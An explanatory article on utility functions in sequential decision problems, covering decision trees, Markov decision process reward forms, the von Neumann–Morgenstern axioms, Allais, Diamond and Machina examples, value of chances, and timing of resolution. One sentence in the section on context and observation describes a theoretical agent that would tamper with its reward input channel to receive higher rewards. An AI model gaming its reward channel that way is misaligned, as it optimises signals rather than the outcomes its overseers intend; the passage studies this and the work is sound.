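# Utility functions over random future outcomes in sequential decision problems

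## What it means to value a move before chance has settled its result

Decision theory is the study of how someone should choose among options when the results are uncertain. Its main tool is the utility function, which assigns a number to each thing the decision-maker might care about, with higher numbers for better things. In a sequential decision problem, the choices come one after another, often with random events in between. For example, a shopkeeper orders stock, customers turn up or stay away, and the shopkeeper orders again.

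A decision-maker in a sequential decision problem has to score moves, which calls for a utility function u(move, context). A move is the option the decision-maker takes at one decision point, and its context is everything else the function may take as input. People usually care about the outcome of a move rather than the move itself, and a later chance event that nobody controls often determines that outcome.

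Someone owns a ticket that they can sell now for 4 or hold until a fair coin is tossed, when it pays 10 on heads and 0 on tails. For simplicity, we take the payments as utilities. The utility of selling is then u(sell, context) = 4. We can't assign a utility to holding in the same way, because before the toss we don't know whether the ticket will pay 10 or 0. The obvious candidate is some average of the two, which needs justification because an average isn't the right choice in every problem.

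### Decision trees, chance nodes and histories

Such a problem is usually drawn as a decision tree, with time running from the root to the tips. The branches at a choice node are the available moves, and the branches at a chance node are the possible results of a random event, each with its probability. For the ticket, the root is a choice node with branches "sell" and "hold". The "sell" branch ends immediately, and the "hold" branch leads to a chance node with branches "heads" and "tails".

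Game theorists describe the same thing without the drawing. Osborne and Rubinstein (2001), in *Extensive Games and Subgame Perfect Equilibrium*, start with a set of action sequences that includes every opening segment of each sequence in it. A function specifies who acts after each unfinished sequence. In their extension to chance, this function can return "chance" instead of a player, and a probability distribution over the available actions then replaces the player's choice. A complete sequence is a history (they write "terminal history"), and an opening segment of one is a partial history. The ticket has the histories (sell), (hold, heads) and (hold, tails), while (hold) is a partial history.

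The things worth valuing are histories, or features of histories, so the ticket's owner starts with a function v on complete sequences: v(sell) = 4, v(hold, heads) = 10, and v(hold, tails) = 0. But the owner needs a function u on moves in contexts. The two functions agree on "sell" because that move completes the history. "Hold" leaves the history incomplete until the coin lands, so v is undefined for "hold" alone.

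Programmers face the same problem. In *Searching Stochastic Game Trees*, posted on the forum of Ludii, a system for describing and playing games, CalumStrath (2024) was trying to build a player for games with random elements. The search needed every random result that could follow a move, but applying the move to a context returned only one. A program that scores the returned position evaluates a single branch of the chance node and treats that score as the value of the whole move. Lecture slides from the University of Washington (2016) give everyday examples of events that need chance nodes in the tree, such as the next card in solitaire or the location of the mines in Minesweeper.

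The result of a move can depend on the decision-maker's later choices as well as on chance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) uses the story of Ulysses, who can sail past the sirens tied to the mast or unbound. If he sails unbound, he will choose again once he hears the song, and he can foresee that he will choose to stay. How good it is to sail unbound therefore depends on that later choice. In general, scoring a move requires assuming a policy for later moves, which is a rule that assigns a move (or a probability for each move) to everything the decision-maker might observe. The ticket example doesn't have this complication, because there is nothing left to decide after "hold".

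### Markov decision processes and the three forms of reward

A tree with two moves and a coin toss at every step has 4¹⁰ histories after ten steps, over a million. A Markov decision process is a more compact model. It has a set of states, each of which summarizes the situation at one step. In state s the decision-maker picks a move a, and the next state s′ arrives with probability P(s′ | s, a). These probabilities depend only on the current state and move, so nothing earlier matters unless the state records it.

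Value enters through rewards, numbers credited at single steps and meant for adding up. Later rewards usually count for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies a reward once for each step of delay, so with γ = 0.8 a reward of 10 that arrives two steps from now counts as 6.4. The discounted total is the return. Batra (2026), in *From Optimal Actions to World Models*, defines the value of a policy π from state s as the expected return of following it:

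V(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | the process starts in s and follows π ]

where r₀, r₁ and so on are the rewards at successive steps.

Three forms of reward are common. R(s) depends only on the state, R(s,a) on the state and the move, and R(s,a,s′) on the state, the move and the next state. The ticket example can be modeled with a starting state, "ticket", and three end states, "sold", "won" and "lost".

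| Form | Selling | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| R(s) | 4 in the state "sold" | 10 in the state "won", 0 in the state "lost" |
| R(s,a) | 4 | one number, which the description of the problem does not supply |
| R(s,a,s′) | 4 | 10 if s′ is "won", 0 if s′ is "lost" |

The function u(move, context) has the form R(s,a), with the state as context. That row has a missing entry because the reward is credited before the outcome is known. In the other two forms, the reward is credited after the transition, so nothing is missing. With R(s), the credit comes one step later, once the process is in its new state, so a γ below 1 shrinks the payments for selling and holding by the same factor. *Connecting Stochastic Optimal Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2022) points out that R(s,a,s′) changes the order of events, since the transition has to happen before the reward can be credited.

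Stock control shows why people want the widest form of reward function, R(s, a, s′), which depends on the current state, the action and the next state. *Transition-based versus State-based Reward Functions for MDPs with Value-at-Risk* (Ma and Yu, 2016) models a warehouse that holds at most two units. Each sale brings in 8, and an order costs a fixed 4 plus 2 per unit. If the warehouse is empty and the manager orders two units for 8, the reward is −8, 0 or 8 when demand is zero, one or two units respectively, and the manager can tell which from the stock left over. R(s) cannot express this, because a warehouse with one unit in stock might have just sold one or none, and might or might not have paid for a delivery.

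An expected reward R(s,a) for each pair of state and move is all the decision-maker needs for choosing when the aim is the highest expected total, but not for some other aims. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) observes that the decision-maker influences the process only through its moves and cannot pick s′, which is a decent argument for using R(s,a). It falls short in an example from Ma and Yu, who give the manager two periods and ask for the best achievable chance of a total of at least 9. With the true rewards, the answer is 0.3125. When they replace each reward with its average for the given state and move, the same calculation gives 0.1875, although the expected total and the policy that maximises it are unchanged.

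A reward assigned to a move before its outcome is known combines the values of the possible outcomes with their probabilities. Batra notes that the same R(s,a,s′) therefore produces a different R(s,a) when the transition probabilities change. If a ticket pays 10 or 0 depending on a coin flip, two owners who agree on what 10 and 0 are worth but disagree about whether the coin is fair will assign the ticket different values before the flip. Someone who sees only one of those values cannot tell whether it reflects a fair coin with a modest prize or an unfavorable coin with a large one.

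Even the third form, R(s,a,s′), can average over the results of chance, because it separates them only when they lead to different states. *Topological Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) starts from the most general model of an environment, which gives a joint probability p(s′, r | s, a) for the next state and the reward, and defines R(s,a,s′) as the expected reward once s′ is known. If the modeller of the ticket had merged "won" and "lost" into one state called "finished", R(ticket, hold, finished) would be a probability-weighted average of 10 and 0.

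### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Why should expectations come into it at all? The standard answer is a theorem of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern from 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, where a lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each. Holding the ticket is a lottery with two prizes, and selling it is a lottery with one. Write A ≼ B for "B is at least as good as A", and {pA, (1−p)B} for the lottery that yields A with probability p and B otherwise. The axioms, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states them, are these:

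- Completeness: for any two lotteries A and B, either A ≼ B or B ≼ A.
- Transitivity: if A ≼ B and B ≼ C, then A ≼ C.
- Continuity: if A ≼ B ≼ C, then for some p the lottery {pA, (1−p)C} is exactly as good as B.
- Independence: if A ≼ B, then {pA, (1−p)C} ≼ {pB, (1−p)C} for every C and every p.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that preferences obey all four if and only if there is a function u on outcomes such that the better of two lotteries is always the one with the higher expected utility,

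EU(L) = p₁u(O₁) + p₂u(O₂) + …

where lottery L yields outcome O₁ with probability p₁, and so on. The function is unique up to the choice of a zero and a unit: u and au + b, with a positive, represent the same preferences.

The utilities are derived from preferences. Suppose a traveller likes Cardiff best, Bangkok next and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has utility 0 and Cardiff has utility 1, Bangkok has utility 3/4. The theorem justifies averaging utilities measured in this way, but not money, points or whatever other numbers are in the table. Averaging the ticket's payments is justified only by the stipulation that they are also utilities.

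The axioms have critics. Continuity implies that some small enough risk of death is worth taking for a gain of ten dollars. Many people deny this, although, as the Encyclopedia notes, the same people would risk crossing a street to pick up a ten-dollar bill. The objection to independence is stronger, because many sensible people violate it in a well-known pair of choices devised by the economist Maurice Allais.

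The theorem starts from a set of outcomes and does not specify what belongs in the set. "Receives 0" and "receives 0 after turning down a sure 4" could be listed as one outcome or two. An owner who would regret turning down the 4 has a reason to list them separately, and the theorem applies equally well to either list. One common defence of Allais' choosers is that their violation of Independence disappears once the description of the outcome includes regret. The Encyclopedia raises the worry that redescription can excuse any violation. Osborne and Rubinstein settle the matter for their games by making the prizes of the lotteries complete histories. This distinguishes as many outcomes as a tree allows, since two outcomes that differ in any move or chance event count as different.

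### What the function may read and what the decision-maker may see

The context is whatever the utility function may take as input. The observation is the part of the context that the decision-maker can see and act on. Confusing the two leads to several errors.

In a variant of the ticket story, someone tosses the coin before the owner decides and covers it with a cup. If the context includes the covered coin, u(hold, context) is 10 when the coin shows heads and 0 when it shows tails, with nothing left to chance. This is a valid utility function, but the owner cannot follow the rule "take the move with the higher u" without lifting the cup, because the rule means holding on heads and selling on tails. A policy must prescribe the same thing in any two contexts that give the same observation, and this rule doesn't. The owner knows no more than before, even though every score is now definite.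 A seed, meaning the stored random numbers that fix later chance events, makes a future toss like the covered coin, with a result that is already fixed but hidden from the owner.

A utility can legitimately depend on hidden facts. The statistician Leonard Savage built his version of expected utility theory on this idea. In his theory, an act assigns an outcome to each possible state of the world, and utility attaches to the outcome in the actual state, which the decision-maker usually doesn't know. The decision-maker therefore compares acts by weighting the utility of each outcome by how probable they believe its state to be.

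The opposite mistake is to make the utility function depend only on the observation, on the ground that nothing else can guide the choice. Suppose the owner learns the result from a faulty screen. A utility function that takes only the screen as input gives the same score to a win and to a false report of one. *A utility-maximizing varient of AIXI*, a post about a theoretical agent that maximises the rewards arriving through its input channel, explains that such an agent can optimise only what it receives and, given the chance, would tamper with the channel to receive higher rewards. The post mentions an earlier repair that defines utility over the entire sequence of actions and observations instead of as a sum of rewards. This widens the domain considerably, but it still excludes any fact that never shows up in an observation.

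The distinction between context and observation hardly matters in some problems. Osborne and Rubinstein define a game of perfect information as one in which each player, when deciding, knows everything that has happened so far. In such a game, context and observation can differ only if the context includes information about the future.

### Ways of closing the gap

A decision-maker must first decide what the utility function applies to, which might be the end state, the whole history or the chances themselves. The most familiar method then values a move by averaging over the outcomes that chance may produce. In well-behaved problems, it is enough to assign a reward to each move and add the rewards up over time. If the value of a new result depends on earlier ones, the decision-maker can include the earlier results in the next context. A modeller can also include the random generator's state,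 so that the move and its context together determine the outcome. Another approach assigns a value directly to a description of the world that leaves chance outcomes unresolved. When the future is too long to work through, the decision-maker can look a limited number of steps ahead and estimate the value of the rest.

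## Deciding what the utility is about: end states, histories or the chances themselves

A utility function's domain is the set of things it assigns numbers to. Two cases that differ only in a respect the domain leaves out get the same number, so the domain is too narrow if the decision-maker prefers one of them to the other.

| Proposed domain | Two cases alike in it | Who might prefer one of them |
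|---|---|---|
| End state of the world | A hiker gets to a summit on foot, or by cable car | A hiker who came for the walk |
| Internal state of the decision-maker | A real climb, or a simulation that feels exactly the same | A climber who wants to have climbed a mountain |
| The move | A doctor prescribes a drug and the patient recovers, or prescribes it and the patient dies | Almost anyone |
| The whole history | A child wins a toy on a coin toss, with a fair coin or with one weighted 99 to 1 in that child's favour | A parent who wants to be fair |

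The faulty screen example in the previous section was the same test applied to observations. A utility function can also combine domains. For example, someone who wants the best results for everybody but refuses to lie cares about both states of the world and moves.

To test whether chances matter in themselves, we need two cases that don't differ in anything else that matters, which is hard to arrange. Stefánsson and Bradley (2015), in *How Valuable are Chances?*, ask whether it is worse to learn that you have a lethal disease if the disease strikes only one person in a billion. A patient who answers yes may be inferring that nobody has developed a treatment for something so rare. In that case the low probability matters only as evidence about treatments. Stefánsson and Bradley avoid this problem by comparing complete descriptions of the world, which already include the facts about treatments.

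### End states and histories

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem applies to any set of outcomes, whether they are end states or whole histories, but the choice between them makes a large difference to what the axioms rule out.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out the usual argument for transitivity, the money pump. Someone likes B at least as much as A and C at least as much as B, yet strictly prefers A to C. Starting with A, they swap it for B, swap B for C, and then pay a dollar to get A back. If only their final possessions count, they have lost a dollar and gained nothing. If histories count, "kept A throughout" and "traded in a circle and ended with A, a dollar poorer" are different outcomes. A person who enjoys trading could rank the second higher, so their preferences over histories need not be circular.

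If utility can depend on any feature of a history, the expected utility axioms don't rule out any policy. For any policy, we can assign utility 1 to every history in which each move is the one the policy prescribes at that point, and utility 0 to all other histories. Following the policy then yields utility 1 for certain, so it maximises expected utility. The axioms constrain behaviour only if something else limits which features of a history can affect utility. In practice, people unknowingly impose such a limit by listing outcomes as sums of money or numbers of lives saved.

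A wide domain can also require many more utility values. The earlier tree, with two moves and a coin toss at each of ten steps, has over a million histories, and a utility function on histories may need a separate number for each. If the decision-maker cares only about the number of heads, eleven numbers are enough. A sensible modeller therefore starts with end states and adds a feature only when the test shows it is needed, for example by changing "on the summit" to "on the summit, having walked".

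Histories still leave out what could have happened but didn't. The sequence (hold, tails) is the same whether or not a buyer had offered 4 for the ticket, but an owner who had turned down an offer might mind the loss much more. Bradley and Stefánsson's *Counterfactual Desirability* extends standard decision theory so that the value of what happens can depend on what could have happened instead. A utility can even depend on the policy itself. Two guards may both stay at their posts through a quiet night, but if one of them would have run from an attack, their commander has reason to care about the difference.

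### Utilities about the move

If the utility depends only on the move, chance causes no difficulty, because the decision-maker can score "hold" without waiting for the coin. Moral rules such as "never lie" seem to work this way. They also fit into ordinary expected utility theory because, as the Encyclopedia explains, a modeller can list the lie as a property of every outcome that follows from it and distinguish the decision-maker's own lies from other people's.

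Absolute prohibitions are more awkward. "Never kill an innocent person" describes a move by its result, which often depends on chance. Driving to work carries some small risk of killing a pedestrian. If avoiding such deaths takes priority over everything else, the driver must choose the option with the lowest risk and consider other things only to break exact ties, which hardly anyone does. A utility about moves avoids the problem of chance only for moves we can identify without knowing their results, such as saying something we believe to be false.

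### Diamond's indivisible good

Economics has a well-known example of the last row of the table, where the decision-maker cares about the probabilities. *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility* (Diamond, 1967) responds to John Harsanyi's argument that a society's welfare is a weighted sum of its members' utilities. Suppose two people equally want one indivisible good. In each pair below, the first number is the first person's utility and the second is the second person's.

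| Option | Coin lands heads | Coin lands tails |
|---|---|---|
| Give the good to the first person | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Let the coin decide | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

Society is indifferent between (1, 0) and (0, 1), so both have the same social utility, say 1. The expected utility is then 1 whether society chooses (1, 0) for certain or tosses a coin between the two. Diamond nevertheless preferred the coin, because it gives the second person a chance.

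No choice of social utilities can accommodate this preference as long as the outcomes are the pairs in the table. The expected utility of the coin toss is an average of two equal numbers, so it can't exceed either. Savage's version of the theory also rules out the preference, through his sure-thing principle, under which we ignore any state of the world in which two options have the same result. Here the options have the same result on heads, and society is indifferent between their results on tails. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), a law review article, discusses Diamond's example in considering whether the sure-thing principle is attractive.

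One person ends up with the good and the other with nothing under either option, so a dislike of unequal final results can't explain a preference for the coin. Suppose the planner values a distribution by adding the square roots of the two people's utilities, which favours equal shares. In what economists call the ex post approach, the planner applies this rule to the final results and gets √1 + √0 = 1 in every cell of the table, so the options still tie. In the ex ante approach, the planner applies it to each person's expected utility before the toss and gets √1 + √0 = 1 for the sure gift and √0.5 + √0.5 ≈ 1.41 for the coin. Only the ex ante approach gives Diamond's answer, because it values the distribution of chances.

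### Machina's parent

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, discusses a mother with one treat and two children. She is indifferent about which child gets it but would rather toss a coin than choose. Suppose giving the treat to either child is worth 1 to her and tossing the coin is worth 1.2.

The coin comes up for her daughter. The mother can now hand over the treat, which is worth 1, or toss again, which is worth 1.2. If she considers only what lies ahead, she will toss again after every result. Her son can point out that a minute ago she preferred a toss to giving his sister the treat, but the obvious reply is that he has already had his chance.

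Many economists have used stories like this to argue that people who depart from expected utility theory make plans they later want to abandon, which leaves them open to exploitation. Machina replies that this argument assumes what it is supposed to prove. These people reject separability, the principle that the value of one possible result doesn't depend on the other results that were possible. The argument requires them to ignore risks that are already in the past, which is a version of separability applied over time. *Betweenness Satisfying Preferences* (1990) quotes Machina's reply and calls it quite compelling.

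It works well for the mother, who wanted one fair toss and got it. Nobody can show that she did badly by her own standards. *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) argues more generally that if someone values a kind of uncertain prospect for its own sake, their behaviour in such sequences doesn't show them to be irrational. Bradley and Stefánsson observe in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* that the debate has mostly concerned aversion to risk and to unknown probabilities, although the same considerations apply to fairness.

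A practical drawback of Machina's answer is that the mother's score for "give it to my daughter" depends on whether there has already been a toss, so the context has to include that fact. If the scoring function takes only the remaining possibilities as input, she will keep tossing forever.

### Putting the procedure into the outcome

Defenders of expected utility reply instead that we described the outcomes badly. "My daughter got the treat because I chose her" and "my daughter got the treat after a fair toss" are different outcomes. Suppose the first has a utility of 1 and the second a utility of 1.2, and likewise for the son. The toss then has an expected utility of ½ × 1.2 + ½ × 1.2 = 1.2. Choosing either child directly has a utility of only 1, so preferring the toss violates no axiom.

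This diagnosis is right for some parents. We can test whether it fits a particular mother by replacing the coin with another procedure that seems just as uncertain to her. For example, she could ask a forgetful old teacher which child behaved better, with no idea what the teacher will say. If she likes using the coin but dislikes asking the teacher, she cares about how the decision is made, not about the probability of one half itself. A history that records the procedure then includes what matters to her.

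The philosopher John Broome has defended redescription as a general strategy. Its best-known use is to justify the choices people make in Allais' example by appealing to regret. This argument is easier to judge with numbers. Someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets at random.

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| L₁ | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| L₂ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
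| L₃ | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| L₄ | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer L₂ to L₁ and L₃ to L₄. Within each pair, the last column is the same for both lotteries, so it does not affect the comparison. The first preference then requires 0.34u(2,400) > 0.01u(0) + 0.33u(2,500), and the second requires the reverse inequality.

Now suppose that drawing ticket 1 in L₁ brings "$0 and the regret of having passed up a certain $2,400", and that the regret lowers the utility of that one outcome by r. With u(0) = 0, u(2,400) = 1 and u(2,500) = 1.04, L₃ has a higher expected utility than L₄, 0.3432 against 0.34. The expected utility of L₁ is 1.0032 − 0.01r and that of L₂ is 1, so L₂ is better if r is greater than 0.32. A moderate amount of regret therefore makes choosing both L₂ and L₃ consistent with maximizing expected utility.

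Broome shares the worry that redescription can excuse any violation of the axioms, and Stefánsson and Bradley mention his warning that using it without restriction makes the theory trivial. The Encyclopedia describes two responses. Some philosophers restrict the differences that may count, by asking either which description gives the simplest good account of the person's attitudes as a whole or which differences a reasonable person could care about. Others accept that the axioms exclude nothing and use expected utility theory to organise someone's beliefs and desires rather than judge them. Under the second response, the theory fits every possible choice, so it cannot advise anybody who is still deciding.

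Detailed outcomes also cause a technical problem. Savage's proof assumes that the decision-maker has preferences over every way of assigning outcomes to states of the world, including options that give the same outcome in every state. If "my daughter got the treat after a fair toss" is an outcome, one of those options assigns it whichever way the coin lands. That option is impossible, because the treat can't be both guaranteed and decided by a fair toss. It is unclear why a rational person should have preferences about impossible options, but Savage's proof requires such preferences.

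### Letting chances carry value

Stefánsson and Bradley object to redescription on other grounds. In one of their examples, Bob's father plans to give a spare watch to Bob's sibling. Bob doesn't want the watch, but he is outraged until his father tosses a coin for it. Describing the possible results for Bob as "no watch, fair treatment" and "no watch, unfair treatment" still implicitly puts probabilities into the outcomes, because the chance Bob had is what makes the treatment fair.

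Stefánsson and Bradley also describe Ann, a mountaineer who values a climb partly because it is dangerous. She wouldn't bother with a climb that carried no risk of death, and she would refuse one where the risk was foolishly high. They argue that the danger explains why she values the excitement and the respect of other climbers, whereas an economist might say that excitement or respect is what she really wants. Ann would value an equally exciting simulated climb less, and she wants respect only if she has earned it by facing real danger.

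Their name for the assumption that Ann and Bob violate is Chance Neutrality: once we know whether something happened, it makes no difference how probable it was. Their proposal is to drop this assumption and put the probabilities openly into the domain. An outcome becomes a pair (w, ch), where w covers the ordinary facts and ch is the distribution of objective chances. A lottery gives each result Aᵢ a chance αᵢ. Writing "ch" for the fact that the chances are as the lottery has them, its value is

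V(ch) = Σᵢ V(Aᵢ and ch) · P(Aᵢ | ch)

where P measures the decision-maker's beliefs. The formula comes from Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, in which the value of any claim is an average over the ways it could be true. Two assumptions turn it into ordinary expected utility:

- The Principal Principle, due to David Lewis, says that someone who knows the chance of an event should believe in it to that degree, so P(Aᵢ | ch) = αᵢ.
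- Chance Neutrality says that V(Aᵢ and ch) = V(Aᵢ).

Substituting both gives V(ch) = Σᵢ αᵢV(Aᵢ), which Stefánsson and Bradley call Linearity. Anyone who rejects Linearity within this framework must give up one of the two assumptions, and the Principal Principle is harder to give up than Chance Neutrality. Suppose Alice knows that one lottery has a 0.3 chance of paying $100 and another has a 0.2 chance, but is more confident of winning the second. She will choose the second, which is plainly a mistake.

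Machina's mother fits this framework. She assigns 1.2 to V(daughter gets the treat, and her chance was ½) and 1 to V(daughter gets the treat, and her chance was 1). She still takes an average weighted by her beliefs, which gives the toss a value of 1.2. The probabilities appear twice in her calculation, as weights and as part of what she values.

To argue that Linearity is optional, critics of expected utility used to cite people who say that every dollar is worth the same to them but who still prefer a certain $30 to an even chance of $100 or nothing. A defender can ask how these people know that every dollar is worth the same to them, since utilities are measured by choices between lotteries. Stefánsson and Bradley concede this weakness and rely instead on a theorem of the economist Matthew Rabin, which requires only choices between bets.

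Under Linearity, someone who turns down a fair coin toss to win $11 or lose $10, however rich she is, can have only one reason: extra dollars are worth less to her the more she has. The eleven dollars she might win are worth no more to her than the ten she might lose, so the eleventh dollar above her present wealth is worth at most 10/11 as much as the tenth dollar below it. She would also refuse the bet if she were $21 richer, so the value of a dollar falls by at least the same factor again over the next $21. The 200th extra dollar is therefore worth at most (10/11)¹⁰, or about 0.39, times as much as that tenth dollar below her present wealth. The values shrink so quickly that even an infinite fortune adds only a limited amount of utility, and she must refuse an even chance of losing $145 or winning an infinite sum.

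Hardly anybody is like that, although plenty of people turn down small bets. The premise that she refuses at every level of wealth is strong, and an extra dollar may be worth more to someone who is close to affording a house. Stefánsson and Bradley accept both points. Their argument requires only that such a person is possible and that she isn't irrational if she takes the huge bet. They also give a version that assumes less. Someone who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever she has under $300,000 must, when she has $290,000, refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion. If she can dislike risk in itself, we can no longer infer from her refusal of small bets that the value of extra money falls so sharply for her.

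Stefánsson and Bradley's proposal only partly avoids making the theory trivial, although they regard it as a disciplined form of redescription that does. If V(w, ch) can depend on ch in any way, we can represent every possible ranking of lotteries with known chances by giving all the outcomes of a lottery whatever value the lottery is supposed to have. The theory still constrains preferences when the chances are unknown, because the decision-maker has to average over what the chances might be.

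In a puzzle due to Daniel Ellsberg, you win a prize by drawing a red ball from one of two urns. One urn is half red and half black, and the other has an unknown mixture. Many people prefer the first urn even when they have no reason to expect more black balls than red in the second. Bradley (2016), in *Ellsberg's Paradox and the value of chances*, explains this by supposing that chances have diminishing marginal utility, as money usually does. For illustration, let a chance c of the prize be worth √c, and let the second urn be either all red or all black with equal probability. The first urn is then worth √0.5 ≈ 0.71, and the second is worth ½√1 + ½√0 = 0.5. The probability of winning is one half in both cases, so the difference in value comes entirely from the uncertainty about the chance.

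A utility about chances is convenient for scoring moves because its value doesn't depend on how the coin lands. If the probabilities are known, "hold" gets a definite value straight away. But chances change over time. On most theories of chance, the daughter's chance of winning is one half before the toss and either 1 or 0 once the coin has landed, even if it is still under a cup. A mother who cares about her daughter's chance therefore has to specify the moment at which it matters. If she thinks a coin already under the cup is just as fair as one she has yet to toss, she values the fact that nobody knew the result, and the utility's domain should record what people knew.

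### When the uncertainty resolves

Two lotteries can have the same outcomes with the same probabilities but differ in when people learn the result. Suppose a fair coin decides whether someone ends up with a final value of 1 or 0 next week, and they can do nothing about it in the meantime. Somebody could toss the coin and announce the result tonight, or wait until next week. The timing can't matter in von Neumann–Morgenstern theory, because it treats a lottery that unfolds in stages as equivalent to a single lottery with the same overall probabilities.

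The economists David Kreps and Evan Porteus dropped this equivalence in 1978 for lotteries that resolve at different times. In their theory, the value now is a function φ of the expected later value, where φ is increasing. Take φ(x) = x² and compare the two possibilities:

- With a late toss, the person knows nothing new tonight. The expected final value is 0.5, so the value tonight is φ(0.5) = 0.25.
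- With an early toss, the person knows the final value tonight. The value is φ(1) = 1 after a win and φ(0) = 0 after a loss. Before the toss these average to 0.5.

This person prefers to know early. If the probability of winning is p, the early toss is worth p and the late one p², so the advantage is p(1 − p), which is largest when the result is most uncertain. The person has this preference because φ is convex (it curves upwards), so the average of φ over several values is at least as high as φ of their average. A concave φ reverses the preference. With φ(x) = √x and p = 1/2, for example, the late toss is worth about 0.71 and the early one 0.5. If φ is a straight line, timing doesn't matter and the method is equivalent to ordinary expected utility. Because φ is increasing, it never changes the ranking of two lotteries that both resolve next week.

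This is separate from the ordinary usefulness of information. The Encyclopedia cites a theorem of I. J. Good that someone who maximises expected utility will always seek free evidence that may bear on a decision. A person with φ(x) = √x might turn it down. Suppose that hearing about a loss tonight would give them time to prepare and so raise the final value of losing from 0 to 0.1. The early toss is then worth ½√1 + ½√0.1 ≈ 0.66, still less than the 0.71 for the later toss. They would prefer to know early only if preparation raised the value of losing above about 0.17. Someone who declines the result of a genetic test, although it would help them plan, may have preferences of this kind.

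With more dates, the decision-maker applies φ once for each period of waiting. Under φ(x) = x², delaying the late toss by one more period lowers its value from 0.25 to φ(0.25) = 0.0625. The final results and their overall probabilities are therefore not enough to score a move. The calculation has to start at the last date and work back through the tree, and the model has to include when each piece of news arrives.

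## Averaging over the outcomes chance may produce

The standard way to score a move before chance has settled its result is to take the expected utility of the outcome, given the move and the context:

U(move, context) = Σ P(outcome | move, context) · v(outcome)

The sum runs over every outcome the move could lead to, and v is the decision-maker's utility function on outcomes. For the ticket, holding is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5 and selling is worth 4, so the owner should hold. The 5 is only a score for the move, and the ticket never pays that amount.

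If the coin lands heads with probability p, holding is worth 10p, which is better than selling when p is above 0.4. So an owner who believes p is 0.5 when it is really 0.45 still makes the right choice. The probabilities should reflect what the owner can observe, so holding is still worth 5 after a fair coin has landed, as long as a cup hides the result.

Some problems have too many outcomes to list. *Introduction to Markov Decision Processes* (Puterman and Chan, 2022) describes the usual remedy, which is to simulate the process many times, drawing each random result with its proper probability, and average the totals. One simulation is too few, because a program that scores "hold" from a single simulated toss gets 10 or 0 and sells the ticket half the time. With 100 tosses, it sells only if fewer than 40 land heads, a probability of about 1.8%.

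### Replacing rewards with their averages

In a Markov decision process, we can apply the same idea to one step at a time. The averaged reward for taking move a in state s is

r(s, a) = Σ P(s′ | s, a) · R(s, a, s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. This supplies the missing entry for holding in the earlier table of reward forms, which is 5.

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* has a richer example, a robot that collects empty drink cans and whose battery is either high or low. The robot can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when its battery is low it can also go and recharge. Searching on a low battery may drain the battery completely, and the robot then has to be rescued and recharged, for a reward of −3. The chapter doesn't specify the other numbers, so suppose a successful search brings in 2 cans on average, waiting brings in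 0.5, and a search on a low battery has a 0.4 chance of draining it. The expected reward for searching on a low battery is then r(low, search) = 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × (−3) = 0.

Replacing R(s, a, s′) with r(s, a) leaves the expected return of every policy unchanged. To prove this, fix a policy and let Sₜ and Aₜ be the state and move at step t. The replacement doesn't affect the transition probabilities, so the policy still produces the same sequences of states and moves with the same probabilities. The expectation of a sum is the sum of the expectations, so the original expected return is

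E[ Σ γᵗ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ] = Σ γᵗ E[ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ]

Now take a single term. We can compute its average in two stages, first over the next state with the current state and move held fixed, and then over the current state and move. This is the law of iterated expectation:

E[ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) ] = E[ E[ R(Sₜ, Aₜ, Sₜ₊₁) | Sₜ, Aₜ ] ] = E[ r(Sₜ, Aₜ) ]

The inner average equals r(Sₜ, Aₜ) because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and move. Substituting this into every term gives E[ Σ γᵗ r(Sₜ, Aₜ) ], the expected return with averaged rewards.

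The argument works for policies that choose at random or use the whole past. For a process that never ends, the sum must also converge. It does if γ is below 1 and no reward exceeds some number M in size, because the total is then at most M/(1 − γ), as Puterman and Chan show.

Replacing a random reward with its average can affect a policy that reacts to the rewards themselves. If the payment is the owner's only way of learning how the coin landed, a constant payment of 5 removes that information. This problem doesn't arise when the states record everything that determines the reward.

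Yang (2023), in *A General Perspective on Objectives of Reinforcement Learning*, reaches the same result by counting how often the process visits each state. Let d(s) = (1 − γ) Σ γᵗ P(Sₜ = s), which is the share of time spent in s when later steps count for less. The expected return of a policy π is then

1/(1 − γ) · Σ d(s) Σ π(a | s) r(s, a)

where the sums run over states and moves, and π(a | s) is the probability that the policy picks a in s. Changing the policy changes how much weight each r(s, a) gets but never changes r(s, a) itself.

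Hedges and Rodríguez Sakamoto (2022) remark in *Value Iteration is Optic Composition* that when transitions are random, we lose no generality by treating the reward as an expected utility from the start. This is true for their aim of maximizing the expected discounted total, but not for the aim of Ma and Yu's warehouse manager.

### Apply the utility function before averaging

So far, the ticket's payments have been utilities. Suppose instead that they are amounts of money, and that the owner has no other wealth and assigns utility √x to having an amount x. Selling now has utility √4 = 2. Holding has expected utility ½√10 + ½√0 ≈ 1.58, so the owner should sell.

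An owner who averages the money first gets 5, then takes the square root to get √5 ≈ 2.24. This is higher than 2, so they wrongly hold the ticket. The figure they calculated is the utility of receiving 5 for certain, which is not one of their options.

For a concave utility function like the square root, the average of the utilities is at most the utility of the average, so averaging the money first makes risky moves look too good. This owner should accept any offer above 2.50, because √2.5 is about 1.58, the same as the average utility of refusing. If they average the money first, they will refuse every offer below 5, which is the wrong choice for offers between 2.50 and 5.

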